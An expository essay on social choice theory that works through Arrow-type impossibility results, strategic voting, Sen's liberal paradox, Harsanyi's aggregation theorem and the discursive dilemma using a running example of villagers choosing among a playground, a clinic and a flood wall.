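Arrow came to defend the Ordering condition by arguing that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it. The economist Charles Plott made this precise in 1973. Suppose a group divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the winners. Its procedure is *path independent* if the result is the same however the options were divided. Plott found that path independence does not require a full ranking. It is enough that whenever the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z, even if ties do not carry over in the same way.

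Piggins (2017) explains in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that this affects only the second half of the proof. If the rule puts B above C and ties C with A, it no longer has to put B above A. Neither the seven nor the six has to win, and the subgroup does not have to shrink.

Loosening Ordering in this way gives a result hardly better than a dictator. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) sets out a theorem he first proved in 1969, that any rule meeting this looser condition and Arrow's other conditions is what he calls a *liberum veto oligarchy*. The members of a fixed subgroup, the oligarchs, get their way whenever they all agree. If they disagree about a pair of options, the group ranks the two equally, so each oligarch can veto any strict ranking.

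Suppose there are two oligarchs, one from the seven and one from the six. They agree only that the clinic is better than the wall, so the group rejects the wall and ties the playground with each of the other two. If the village wants to treat everyone alike, all seventeen must be oligarchs, and the three uses tie. Making everyone an oligarch is close to Adler's Unanimity Rule, except that it ties options his rule leaves unranked.

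A group that wants only a best option might require even less: that its strict comparisons never form a cycle. Suppose its rule also meets Universal domain, Pareto and Independence, and responds to changes of mind as May required, so that one extra vote breaks a tie. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that some member still has a veto if there are at least four people and three options.

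The village can avoid vetoes by dropping May's requirement. Suppose it ranks one option above another only if at least 12 of the 17 villagers do. A cycle of three options would then need at least 36 votes, 12 for each step. But a villager with a consistent ranking can agree with only two of the three steps, so there can be at most 34. The rule treats everyone alike, and no single villager can block a ranking. It puts the clinic above the wall, with 13 votes, and leaves the other two pairs tied. This rules out the wall, but the village still has to choose between the playground and the clinic. The threshold must also rise as options are added to prevent cycles, and with 17 or more options it reaches unanimity, which gives everyone a veto again.

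### Choosing without a ranking

Perhaps the village should choose an option without ranking them. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces Arrow's result mainly to a combination of two requirements. The first is that a choice should not depend on people's preferences about unavailable options. The second, which he calls *fixity*, is that choices should follow from a single collective ranking that stays the same whatever options are available.

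A group can keep the first requirement and drop fixity by holding a new Borda count on whatever options it has. With all three uses available, the village picks the clinic. If surveyors rule out the wall, it holds a new count and picks the playground by 11 to 6.

This violates *contraction consistency*, which requires that a winner still win when some of the losing options are removed. In the village, any rule that follows the majority when two options remain must violate this condition, because each of the three options loses to one of the others. *Expansion consistency* requires that an option chosen from each of two sets be among those chosen when the sets are combined. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) shows that this condition also significantly limits voting rules, although it looks milder.

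Under the Borda count, people can sometimes change the result by adding an option to the list. If the list had only the playground and the clinic, the six who want the clinic could make it win by proposing a wall. So a village may have reason to care what it would have chosen from a shorter list, even if it acts only once.

A further theorem, about single choices, does not involve shorter lists. A rule is *monotonic* if a winning option still wins after any change in which nobody moves another option from below it to above it. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that if there are at least three options, each of which wins under some profile, and nobody ranks two options equally, then a monotonic rule that always picks exactly one winner must be a dictatorship.

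The village's usual rules fail monotonicity, though it sounds like a mild condition. The clinic wins the Borda count by 19 points to 18. If two of the four who rank the wall first move the playground above it, the playground wins by 20 to 19, though everyone still ranks the clinic where they did before. With the original rankings, the playground wins a count of first places with 7. If four of the six who rank the clinic first put the wall ahead of it, the wall wins with 8, though all six still rank the playground last.

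The majority cycle helps explain why the condition is so demanding. If a monotonic rule picks the clinic, it must still pick the clinic after every villager moves the wall to last place and keeps the other two options in the same order, because no option has risen above the clinic on anybody's list. But eleven villagers now rank the playground first and the clinic second, and only six rank them the other way round, so the minority's choice wins what is in effect a contest between two options. The same happens, with different options, if the rule picks the playground or the wall.

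### Misreporting

Monotonicity matters even to people who find it unappealing, because a rule that never rewards lying has to satisfy it. Suppose one villager changes her ranking without moving anything above the current winner, X, and the winner becomes Y. If she originally ranked Y above X, she could have got Y by reporting the new ranking while she still held the old one. If she originally ranked Y below X, she still does, and she could now get X back by reporting the old ranking.

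Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if a rule accepts every profile, names exactly one winner, and allows at least three options to win, then either it is a dictatorship or, under some profile, somebody can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves this with the two steps used for Arrow's theorem. It extends a subgroup's control from one option to all of them, then shrinks the subgroup to one person.

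A single voter can change the village's decision by misreporting their ranking. Suppose the village uses the Borda count and breaks ties in the playground's favor. If one of the seven voters dishonestly moves the clinic from second place to last, the clinic drops to a tie with the playground at 18 points, and the playground wins.

The plan can backfire if others in her bloc do the same. Each false ranking takes a point from the clinic and gives one to the wall. With two or three false rankings, the playground wins outright. With five, the wall, which the bloc likes least, beats the playground by 19 to 18, and with all seven the wall wins by 21 to 18.

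So it can be hard to know which lie will work, and some theorists find this reassuring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1989 result by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick that for some rules, working out how to vote strategically can be computationally intractable. This difficulty would not protect the village, where anyone who can guess the other rankings can work out on paper which lie will succeed. In the Middle Ages, Llull and Cusanus recommended that electors swear to be truthful and strip themselves of all sins before voting.

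Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue that some strategic voting is harmless. A Nader supporter who voted for Gore in 2000 to keep Bush out was helping a candidate he preferred to Bush. In a count of first places, four of the six could likewise vote for the wall, a compromise they prefer to the playground, and the wall would then win by 8 to 7. But the seven who bury the clinic under the Borda count claim to prefer the wall to it, when they like the wall least.

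The theorem also weakens McLean's defence of Independence. Every acceptable rule for three or more options sometimes lets people gain by misreporting, so the practical question is how often this happens and how easily people can tell when it will.

### Sen's liberal paradox

So far the Pareto condition has seemed the safest of Arrow's five. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that it conflicts with even a small amount of individual liberty, and his argument does not need Independence or a full collective ranking. It has four premises:

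1. The rule accepts every profile.
2. The group's strict comparisons never form a cycle.
3. The Pareto condition holds.
4. At least two people each have a pair of options that they alone settle, because the difference between those options is their own business.

Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

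Lewd gets to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude gets to make the same decision for himself and would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto condition ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". These rankings form a cycle in which every option is worse than another by one of the premises, so even a group that needs only one best option can't find one.

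Sen concluded that a unanimous preference sometimes has to give way. If the only reason for Prude to read the book is that Lewd enjoys the thought of it and Prude wants to keep it from Lewd, it is not clear that their agreement should count for much. A second reply is that the rule need not accept every profile. Lewd and Prude both meddle, and the cycle would disappear if people cared only about their own reading. This reply helps explain when liberty and unanimity are compatible, but it leaves open what to do when people meddle.

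Other critics, among them Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, think the fourth premise misdescribes rights. One alternative is to treat Lewd's right as a freedom to pick up the book or leave it, which implies nothing about how society should rank the results. This removes the contradiction, but if each man does as he pleases, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

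Saari traces the paradox to the same source as Arrow's theorem. When one person decides how a pair is ranked without regard to the rest of the rankings, the method again ignores the information that those rankings are consistent.

The problem does not arise with the village's three options, because the villagers own the plot jointly and nobody has a private claim over what goes on it. It could arise if one version of the clinic needed a path through somebody's garden.

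### Single-peaked rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters may have any combination of rankings. It does not apply to majority voting when the number of voters is odd and all their rankings are single-peaked along the same line. The economist Duncan Black showed this in 1948 and also found that the winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has no more than half of the others' favourites on either side. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, when rankings are single-peaked in this way, rules of this median type also give nobody a reason to misreport their ranking.

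One option could beat both of the others even if the villagers still disagreed on what to build. Suppose they came to see the three options as lying on a line from recreation to safety, with the playground at one end, the wall at the other and the clinic in between. The rankings of the seven and the six already fit this line, but the ranking of the four does not, because they put the wall first and the clinic last. If the four thought in terms of safety, they would presumably put the clinic second, and it would then beat the playground by 10 to 7 and the wall by 13 to 4.

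Several theorists have suggested that discussion tends to produce this sort of *meta-agreement*, in which people agree on what the disagreement is about. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In these polls, researchers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. The nine polls, each with between 132 and 343 participants, asked people to rank options on thirteen issues, including energy policy in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

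For each issue, the researchers found the line along which the most participants' rankings were single-peaked, and recorded the share that were. The village would score 13 out of 17, or 0.76. With three options and no ties, the score cannot fall below two-thirds, so the village's score is not far above the minimum. With four options, the minimum is one-third.

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average score before | Average change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
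|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

(The last two columns divide participants by how much they knew at the end, and leave out three of the low-attention issues, for which there was no usable measure of knowledge.)

The average score rose by 0.10 over all thirteen issues. The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, came when residents of the New Haven area ranked ways for towns to share property-tax revenue, where the options had a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing. Agreement about first choices fell slightly on average and rose on only four issues, so people did not simply converge on the same favourite.

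The New Haven poll also provides some evidence that the discussions caused the change. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half started with the local airport. In each half, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came around the time people discussed it, not while they were reading the briefing materials at home.

The results are less encouraging for a group that is already stuck in a cycle. List and colleagues report a Condorcet winner on all thirteen issues both before and after deliberation, so there was no cycle at the top for the weekends to resolve. The average score also did not rise on the issues that people had already thought about most, and villagers arguing over their only plot of land would probably have thought about it a great deal already.

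A high score doesn't rule out a cycle either. If two of the four moved the clinic up to second place, 15 of the 17 rankings would fit the line, for a score of 0.88. That is higher than the full sample scored on any issue in the polls, before or after deliberation. But the playground would still beat the clinic by 9 to 8, so the cycle would remain unless a third villager also changed her ranking.

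## Combining strengths of value

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A villager who would lose her house without the wall (C) and one who only slightly prefers it both rank it first, so an obvious remedy is to collect strengths too. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this doesn't help unless the strengths are comparable between people.

To see why, suppose each villager's scores show only how large that villager's own likes and dislikes are relative to each other. We could then multiply anyone's scores by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without losing any information. A villager who scores the playground (A) 10 and the clinic (B) 6 could just as well write 1,000 and 0, because rescaling can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. Arrow's Independence condition lets a rule use only the scores for the two options being compared. Those two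 scores show only which option she prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proves that a dictatorship still follows when the numbers come from people's choices among gambles.

### What each rule has to compare

To add up strengths of value, we must be able to compare people's gains and losses, but not their levels. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) defines this kind of comparability by two changes that don't affect the ranking of options, which are adding a different constant to each person's scores and multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number. Adding 100 to all of one villager's scores, for example, raises all three totals by 100, so the order stays the same. But if a point from each of the seven were worth 2.5 points from anybody else, the playground would beat the wall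 by 183 to 181.5.

The *worst-off rule* ranks options by the lowest score each gives anyone. It requires comparisons of level: for example, a member of the six is worse off with the playground, at 0, than a member of the seven is with the wall, at 5. The size of the difference doesn't affect the ranking. The political philosopher John Rawls is the best-known defender of priority for the worst-off, though his principle applied to a society's basic institutions, not to single decisions.

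The *Nash product* multiplies everyone's scores for each option together. The mathematician John Nash used it in 1950 to work out how two people should settle a bargain. Doubling one villager's scores doubles the product for every option and leaves their ranking unchanged, so nobody has to compare one person's points with another's. But each person's scale needs a meaningful zero. In Nash's theory, zero is the value of what that person gets if the bargaining fails.

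| Rule | A | B | C | What must be comparable or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 78 | 102 | 129 | Gains and losses |
| Nash product | 0 | 0 | about 415 trillion | Each person's zero |
| Worst-off | 0 | 0 | 5 | Levels |

The wall wins under all three rules. It wins under the last two because it is the only option that leaves nobody at zero. The result under the product rule depends on where each person's zero is set. Suppose the plot stays empty if the village can't agree, and the seven would score an empty plot at 5 while everyone else would score it at 0. If each person's zero is set at their score for the empty plot, the wall gains the seven nothing, and all three products are zero.

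The rules can also disagree. If one option gives two people scores of 10 and 1 and another gives them 5 each, the sum favours the first by 11 to 10, while the product favours the second by 25 to 10. The worst-off rule gives even more weight to the lowest score than the product does. It ranks a 5 for all seventeen villagers above a 10 for sixteen of them and a 4 for the last, while the sum and the product both rank the second option higher.

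None of this helps a village that can't compare the strengths of different people's values at all. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If one such increase counts the same for everybody, we have a common unit. But then people who notice finer differences in their happiness count for more, and it isn't obvious that they should.

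Arrow said that he would have liked to be a utilitarian, but "I have nowhere those utilities come from." In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel builds on this by asking what it would mean to add well-being. We can add two lengths by laying rods end to end, but it is unclear what the sum of two minerals' hardness would be. Well-being could be like length if, for example, we could join pleasant and painful episodes end to end and compare the resulting longer episodes.

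Nebel shows that if well-being has this additive structure and we can compare it between people, then adding it up is the only rule that meets four conditions: the Pareto condition, a weakened Independence condition, equal treatment of people, and a requirement that the group's ranking have the same structure. If we can't compare well-being between people, only dictatorship meets the corresponding conditions. Nebel leaves open whether well-being has this structure.

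### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding individuals' strengths of value, starting from how people choose under risk.

Expected utility theory, in the version by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns a person who ranks lotteries as well as certain outcomes. If her ranking is complete and consistent, has no sudden jumps as the odds change, and stays the same when we mix both lotteries with a third in equal proportion, we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*. She then always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighted by the odds. (Decision theorists call the condition about mixing "independence", but it isn't Arrow's condition.)

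If the village's scores are utilities, they represent preferences between gambles. Each of the seven would find the clinic as good as a 20 percent chance of the playground and an 80 percent chance of the wall, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. Each of the six would find the wall as good as a 90 percent chance of the clinic and a 10 percent chance of the playground.

Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* has three premises. Each member's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, and so does the group's. The group is also indifferent between two lotteries if all its members are, and prefers one if some members prefer it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights, plus perhaps a constant.

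A case with two people shows why. Mina and Omar each have a leaking roof, and the village has money for repairs. Each cares only about their own roof, and has a utility of 1 if the village repairs it and 0 if not. Let the village's utility be 0 if it repairs neither roof, *a* if it repairs only Mina's and *b* if it repairs only Omar's. Let *w* be the village's utility for a plan of partial repairs that gives Mina a utility of 0.6 and Omar 0.8.

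1. Toss a coin between the plan and no repairs. Mina's expected utility is 0.3 and Omar's is 0.4.
2. Instead, hold a draw with a 30 percent chance of repairing only Mina's roof, a 40 percent chance of repairing only Omar's, and a 30 percent chance of repairing neither. Their expected utilities are again 0.3 and 0.4.
3. Both neighbours are indifferent between the toss and the draw, so the village must be too.
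4. By expected utility theory, the toss is worth *w*/2 to the village and the draw is worth 0.3*a* + 0.4*b*. So *w* = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*.

Similar steps work for other plans. The weight *a* must be positive because repairing only Mina's roof is better for her than no repairs and no worse for Omar. The weight *b* must be positive for a similar reason.

Neither the Nash product nor the worst-off rule fits these premises. Both rules give a value of 1 to repairing both roofs and 0 to repairing only one or neither. A coin toss over whose roof to repair then has an expected value of 0, while a coin toss between repairing both and repairing neither has an expected value of one-half. But each neighbour has an even chance of a repair under either toss, so both neighbours are indifferent between the tosses, and the village should be too. If the village instead applies either rule to the neighbours' expected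 utilities, it respects their indifference, but its own ranking violates expected utility theory.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. In the village, each bloc has a different favourite, so any of the three uses can win if the bloc that prefers it gets enough weight. Harsanyi later proposed choosing units for people's utilities that make all the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that none of the theorem's premises justifies this. If the village gives Mina's utility twice the weight of everyone else's, doubling the numbers on her scale makes the weights equal, but the village still favours her.

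Mongin closes part of the gap with a version of the theorem that covers every possible profile of utilities at once. Adding an Independence condition keeps the weights the same whatever people's utilities are. If swapping utilities between people also makes no difference, the weights must be equal. Manel Baucells and Lloyd Shapley instead build up the weights from comparisons that pairs of members have already agreed on.

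Some critics complain that Harsanyi assumed from the start that different people's gains and losses can be compared. The philosopher John Broome traces this assumption to the premise that the group can rank every pair of lotteries, since a village that can always choose between Mina's roof and Omar's is already weighing one against the other. Mongin doubts that it comes from any single premise. Both think the theorem still adds something, because it takes us from knowing only that people can be compared to the specific comparisons utilitarians make, in which one person's gain always trades against another's loss at a fixed rate.

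The theorem also assumes that all members accept the same probabilities. When they don't, they can all favour the same gamble for opposite reasons, and the argument fails.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Readers often confuse the theorem with a different, earlier argument that Harsanyi published in 1953. In that argument, an impartial observer chooses a use for the plot while facing an equal chance of becoming each of the seventeen villagers, with that villager's circumstances and preferences. If the observer follows expected utility theory and the scores are utilities on a common scale, the playground is worth 4.6, the clinic 6 and the wall 7.6. These averages are the sums divided by seventeen, so ranking by average and ranking by sum agree whenever the population is fixed.

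In this argument, the equal weights come from the equal chances. The aggregation theorem assumes neither an observer nor equal chances, and Harsanyi thought its philosophical assumptions were "almost trivial" by comparison. Rawls objected to assigning any probabilities under this kind of ignorance, and argued that people who didn't know their place in society would protect themselves against ending up in the worst one.

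Mongin and Pivato raise a problem about identity. Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's traits, but presumably not all of them, and if she sets aside every preference of her own, it's unclear who is choosing. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out that the observer also needs some attitude to risk. A cautious observer and a bold one could rank the village's options differently, and impartiality doesn't determine which ranking to follow.

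### Do the numbers measure well-being?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the theorem adds up numbers that describe how people choose between gambles. For example, one of the seven members finds the clinic exactly as good as a gamble with a 20 percent chance of the playground and an 80 percent chance of the wall. Having the clinic instead of the wall might improve her life a fifth as much as having the playground instead of the wall. Or it could improve her life only a tenth as much, and she values the clinic as highly as the gamble because she dislikes gambling.

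This affects the recommendation derived from the theorem. If a person's well-being were the square of her utility, a sum of utilities would be a sum of square roots of well-being, so an extra unit of well-being would count for more the worse off its recipient was. Philosophers call that view prioritarianism, and its defenders present it as a rival to utilitarianism.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the early utilitarians may never have had a definite quantity in mind. By comparison, a box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide if the phrase refers to width, but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary talk of bigger boxes doesn't settle which is meant. If talk of *how much* better one life is than another was similarly indefinite, Harsanyi was free to define it by people's attitudes to gambles. On that definition,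 he could show that the good of the group is a sum of well-being, though Greaves accepts that it is only a weighted sum.

The reply works only if there was no definite quantity to begin with. Sen thought introspection gives us such a quantity, and just-perceivable steps of happiness would be another. Greaves doubts that introspection is enough to give a word a precise meaning, and tentatively concludes that "well-being" was indeterminate.

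Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the objection shows that utilities *might* not measure well-being, but that anyone who says they don't needs a further argument. Mongin notes that the experimental evidence is mostly unfavourable to Harsanyi, because utilities derived from gambles tend not to match the differences in preference that people reveal in other ways. The village could avoid the dispute by asking people directly how much each use matters to them, as assumed in the table. But then the theorem would support adding up the scores only if the scores also described how the villagers would gamble.

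### Fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to a different premise, that the group should follow expected utility theory. Suppose the money covers only one roof, and Mina and Omar have equal weight. Repairing either roof is then equally good, so expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin to choose between them is just as good as giving the money to Mina. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Omar a fair chance.

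Harsanyi answered that a group should be as rational as a person. Sen replied that this assumes the point in dispute, since Diamond's example casts doubt on whether rationality requires a group to follow expected utility theory. Two further replies concern what lotteries can achieve, and Epstein and Segal try to answer both in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992).

One objection is that the tossing would never stop. If Mina wins, the village must again choose between giving her the money and tossing a coin, and the reason for tossing seems as good as before. Epstein and Segal answer that Omar has now had his chance, so he and Mina no longer have equal claims.

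In one example, a group has two units of money and a medical treatment that only one of its two members can have. The treatment is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The group wants to maximize the product of the two people's expected utilities, so it plans to toss a coin for the treatment and split the money. Each person then expects 7, and the product is 49. If the group recalculates after the toss using only the actual result, it will give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But if it also counts what each person would have had under the other result, giving the loser all the money lowers the winner's expectation to 6 and raises the loser's to 7.5. The product is then only 45, so the group keeps to its plan.

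The drawback is that the group's choice now depends on something that never happened. Epstein and Segal accept this because they think a group should respect the process by which it reached a decision. Keeping a promise can be reasonable for much the same reason.

Harsanyi's other reply was that birth and upbringing are already a lottery, so a bureaucrat's lottery adds nothing. He thought few people would want to redistribute genes at random just to make their allocation fairer. Epstein and Segal agree that a second lottery may be pointless, or even harmful, after a natural one. They recommend a lottery only between options that are equally good at the time. They don't specify how far back to look for earlier chances, so a village that tosses coins for fairness has to decide which past luck to count.

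Epstein and Segal replace expected utility theory's condition about mixing with two others. The first is weaker than the original and requires only that when two lotteries are equally good for the group, swapping their probabilities in a mixture makes no difference. The second contradicts expected utility theory by making an even mixture of two such lotteries better than either if some members prefer one and some prefer the other. With the usual Pareto and continuity conditions, the group's ranking must then follow a formula that may include squares of utilities and products of pairs of them. For two people, the Nash product is one such formula.

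A fair lottery can hurt the people who lose. If the village drew lots, with two chances in seven for the playground and five for the wall, everyone's expected score would be at least 6.4, compared with only 5 for each of the seven if the wall were certain. But the expected total would fall from 129 to about 114, and if the playground were drawn, six villagers would get nothing.

Mongin and Pivato describe a similar conflict from the work of Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. The first option gives two people 3 and 1 for certain. The second uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The toss equalises their expectations at 2 but guarantees a more unequal result. Someone who rejects Harsanyi's premise for the sake of equality must still decide whether to equalise expectations or results.

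### Giving everyone the same range

A village that doubts its scores are comparable could rescale them so that each person's worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1. Mongin and Pivato call this *relative utilitarianism* and report that several economists have derived it from axioms.

| Villagers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each of the 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each of the 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
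| Total | 7.8 | 7.4 | 9.4 |

After rescaling, the wall still ranks first, but the playground is now ahead of the clinic. The seven had used only the top half of the scale, from 5 to 10, while everyone else had used all of it, so rescaling doubled the seven's differences relative to the others'. The seven's differences would have to count about two and a half times as much, rather than twice, to put the playground ahead of the wall too.

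Whether rescaling is an improvement depends on why the seven used a narrow range of scores. If they dislike extreme numbers, rescaling corrects for a difference in how people use the scale. If they really have less at stake, it exaggerates their interests. We can't tell which from the scores, so a village that rescales is making a judgment about fairness. It is deciding that the gap between each person's best and worst options should count equally, without knowing how much each person has at stake.

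The result also depends on the list of options. Suppose somebody proposes a car park that every villager scores at 0. The seven's scale now runs from 0 to 10 like everyone else's, and the totals become 7.8 for the playground, 10.2 for the clinic and 12.9 for the wall. Adding an option that nobody wants has put the clinic back ahead of the playground, so the rule violates Arrow's Independence condition.

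Rescaling also removes the wall's advantage under the product and worst-off rules. Each of the three uses is some bloc's worst option, so each now leaves that bloc at 0, and both rules end in a three-way tie.

### One person facing everyone's outcomes

Cleo Nardo proposes *aggregative principles* as a way to avoid giving scores to whole societies. A utilitarian planner assigns a number to each social outcome and picks the outcome with the highest number. A planner following an aggregative principle combines everyone's personal outcomes into one outcome for a single person, and does what a self-interested human would choose if they faced that outcome. The person might live all the lives one after another, have an equal chance of living each, or live one of them without knowing the odds.

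Nardo proves that an aggregative principle and a utilitarian one permit exactly the same choices under three conditions:

- The self-interested human always picks the personal outcome with the highest personal utility.
- The utility of a combined outcome is the matching combination of the separate utilities. This means the sum for lives in sequence, the average for equal chances, and the minimum for unknown odds.
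- The utilitarian's social utility combines people's utilities in that same way.

The last condition makes social utility a combination of personal utilities, and the second makes it equal to the utility of the combined outcome. The planner and the self-interested human therefore maximise the same number. If the village's scores are personal utilities and the conditions hold, the human chooses the wall in every version, because it has the highest sum, average and minimum.

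Nardo thinks the conditions are only roughly true. For lives in sequence, the second condition requires adding value in the way Nebel describes for episodes joined end to end, and people don't seem to value their lives that way. They prefer a life that improves to one that declines, even when both contain the same moments, and after reading *Moby Dick* they would often rather read *Oliver Twist* than reread *Moby Dick*. Someone who had to live all seventeen villagers' lives might therefore want those lives to differ, even if the total were somewhat lower.

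If the chances are equal, the second condition is the main claim of expected utility theory. Nardo finds this more realistic, though a person might dislike uncertainty for its own sake. If the odds are unknown, the condition requires complete pessimism, so that a chance of a comfortable life would add nothing to the prospect of a terrible one.

Nardo sees these failures as a possible advantage, because an aggregative principle could keep the attractive results of utilitarianism and avoid some of the strange ones. The third condition already assumes a utilitarian formula, or Rawls's minimum in the version with unknown odds, so the equivalence is not an independent argument for utilitarianism. The approach also needs a chooser, who must have some tastes. Someone who loves playgrounds and someone who fears floods could face the same seventeen lives and choose differently, and the same difficulty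 had already arisen for Harsanyi's observer.

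## Agreeing on the action but not on the reasons

So far the villagers have reported how they rank or score the options, but not why. Their reasons raise a further problem, because a group can accept every reason for an action and still reject the action. Members can also agree on an action while rejecting each other's reasons for it.

Suppose the village asks a committee of Ines, Tom and Ruth whether to build the flood wall. All three agree that the village should build it if and only if the wall would hold and the land behind it is worth protecting.

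| | Would the wall hold? | Is the land worth protecting? | Should the village build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the committee votes two to one for each premise and two to one against the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because only Ines accepts both premises.

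In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described how the problem arises in courts. A majority of judges might find that a contract was valid, and a majority might find that the defendant broke it, yet a majority might also find the defendant not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*.

The village's majority cycle has the same structure. We can read each villager's ranking as a set of judgments about which options are better than others. Majorities accept that the playground is better than the clinic and that the clinic is better than the wall, but reject the conclusion that the playground is better than the wall. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting on each proposition can produce an inconsistent result if and only if the propositions and their negations include three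 or more that cannot all be true together, although the rest could be if we dropped any one.

### The List and Pettit theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. No rule for combining the members' judgments meets all of these conditions:

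- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational in the sense given in the last condition.
- **Anonymity:** if members swapped their sets of judgments, the result would stay the same.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.
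- **Collective rationality:** the group accepts each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts.

The committee's votes are enough to prove this for three people. Two members accept that the wall would hold, two accept that the land is worth protecting, and two accept that these are not both true. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that propositions with equal support must be treated equally. The committee must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept that both premises are true, which contradicts its rejection of each one.

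For a larger odd number of members, we can add pairs in which one person accepts both premises and the other rejects both. For an even number, we can choose a profile in which as many people accept "both" as accept "not both", so the group must again accept the two statements together or accept neither.

List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the most demanding condition. The committee set out to treat some propositions as reasons for others, and systematicity prevents a group from doing that. Weakening anonymity helps less, since Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later showed that the impossibility remains even if we require only that no member be a dictator.

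### Which questions to vote on

In *premise-based* voting, the committee votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion from the results, so it builds the wall. In *conclusion-based* voting, it votes only on whether to build, and it doesn't build. In a third method, the committee takes all the questions in a fixed order and decides each one by majority vote, unless the answer already follows from its earlier ones.

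| Order of questions | Would it hold? | Worth protecting? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, worth, build | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold, build, worth | Yes | No | No |
| Worth, build, hold | No | Yes | No |

The answers in each row are consistent, but the last question always gets the answer that the majority rejects. Whoever sets the order can decide whether the village gets a wall, and also which reason it gives if it doesn't. (A rule that looks for the consistent set of answers closest to the members' own, as the Kemeny rule does with rankings, ends in a tie between these three rows.)

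Premise-based voting gives the village a reason for what it does, but it can overrule even a unanimous committee. Suppose Tom and Ruth accept a third premise, that the village can afford the wall, and Ines rejects it. Each premise now has two votes, so the committee builds a wall that all three members oppose.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, studied how often voting on premises violates the Pareto condition in this way. In this case, the committee can avoid the violation by requiring more than two-thirds support for each premise. If all three pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member must accept all three. But this remedy doesn't work for more complicated decisions. Suppose the village will build if the wall meets at least two of four criteria. All three members think it meets the first, and each thinks it also meets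 a different one of the other three. They all want to build, but a majority finds only one criterion met. Nehring proves that for decisions of this form, every non-dictatorial rule that settles the criteria separately overrides a unanimous view for some combination of members' views.

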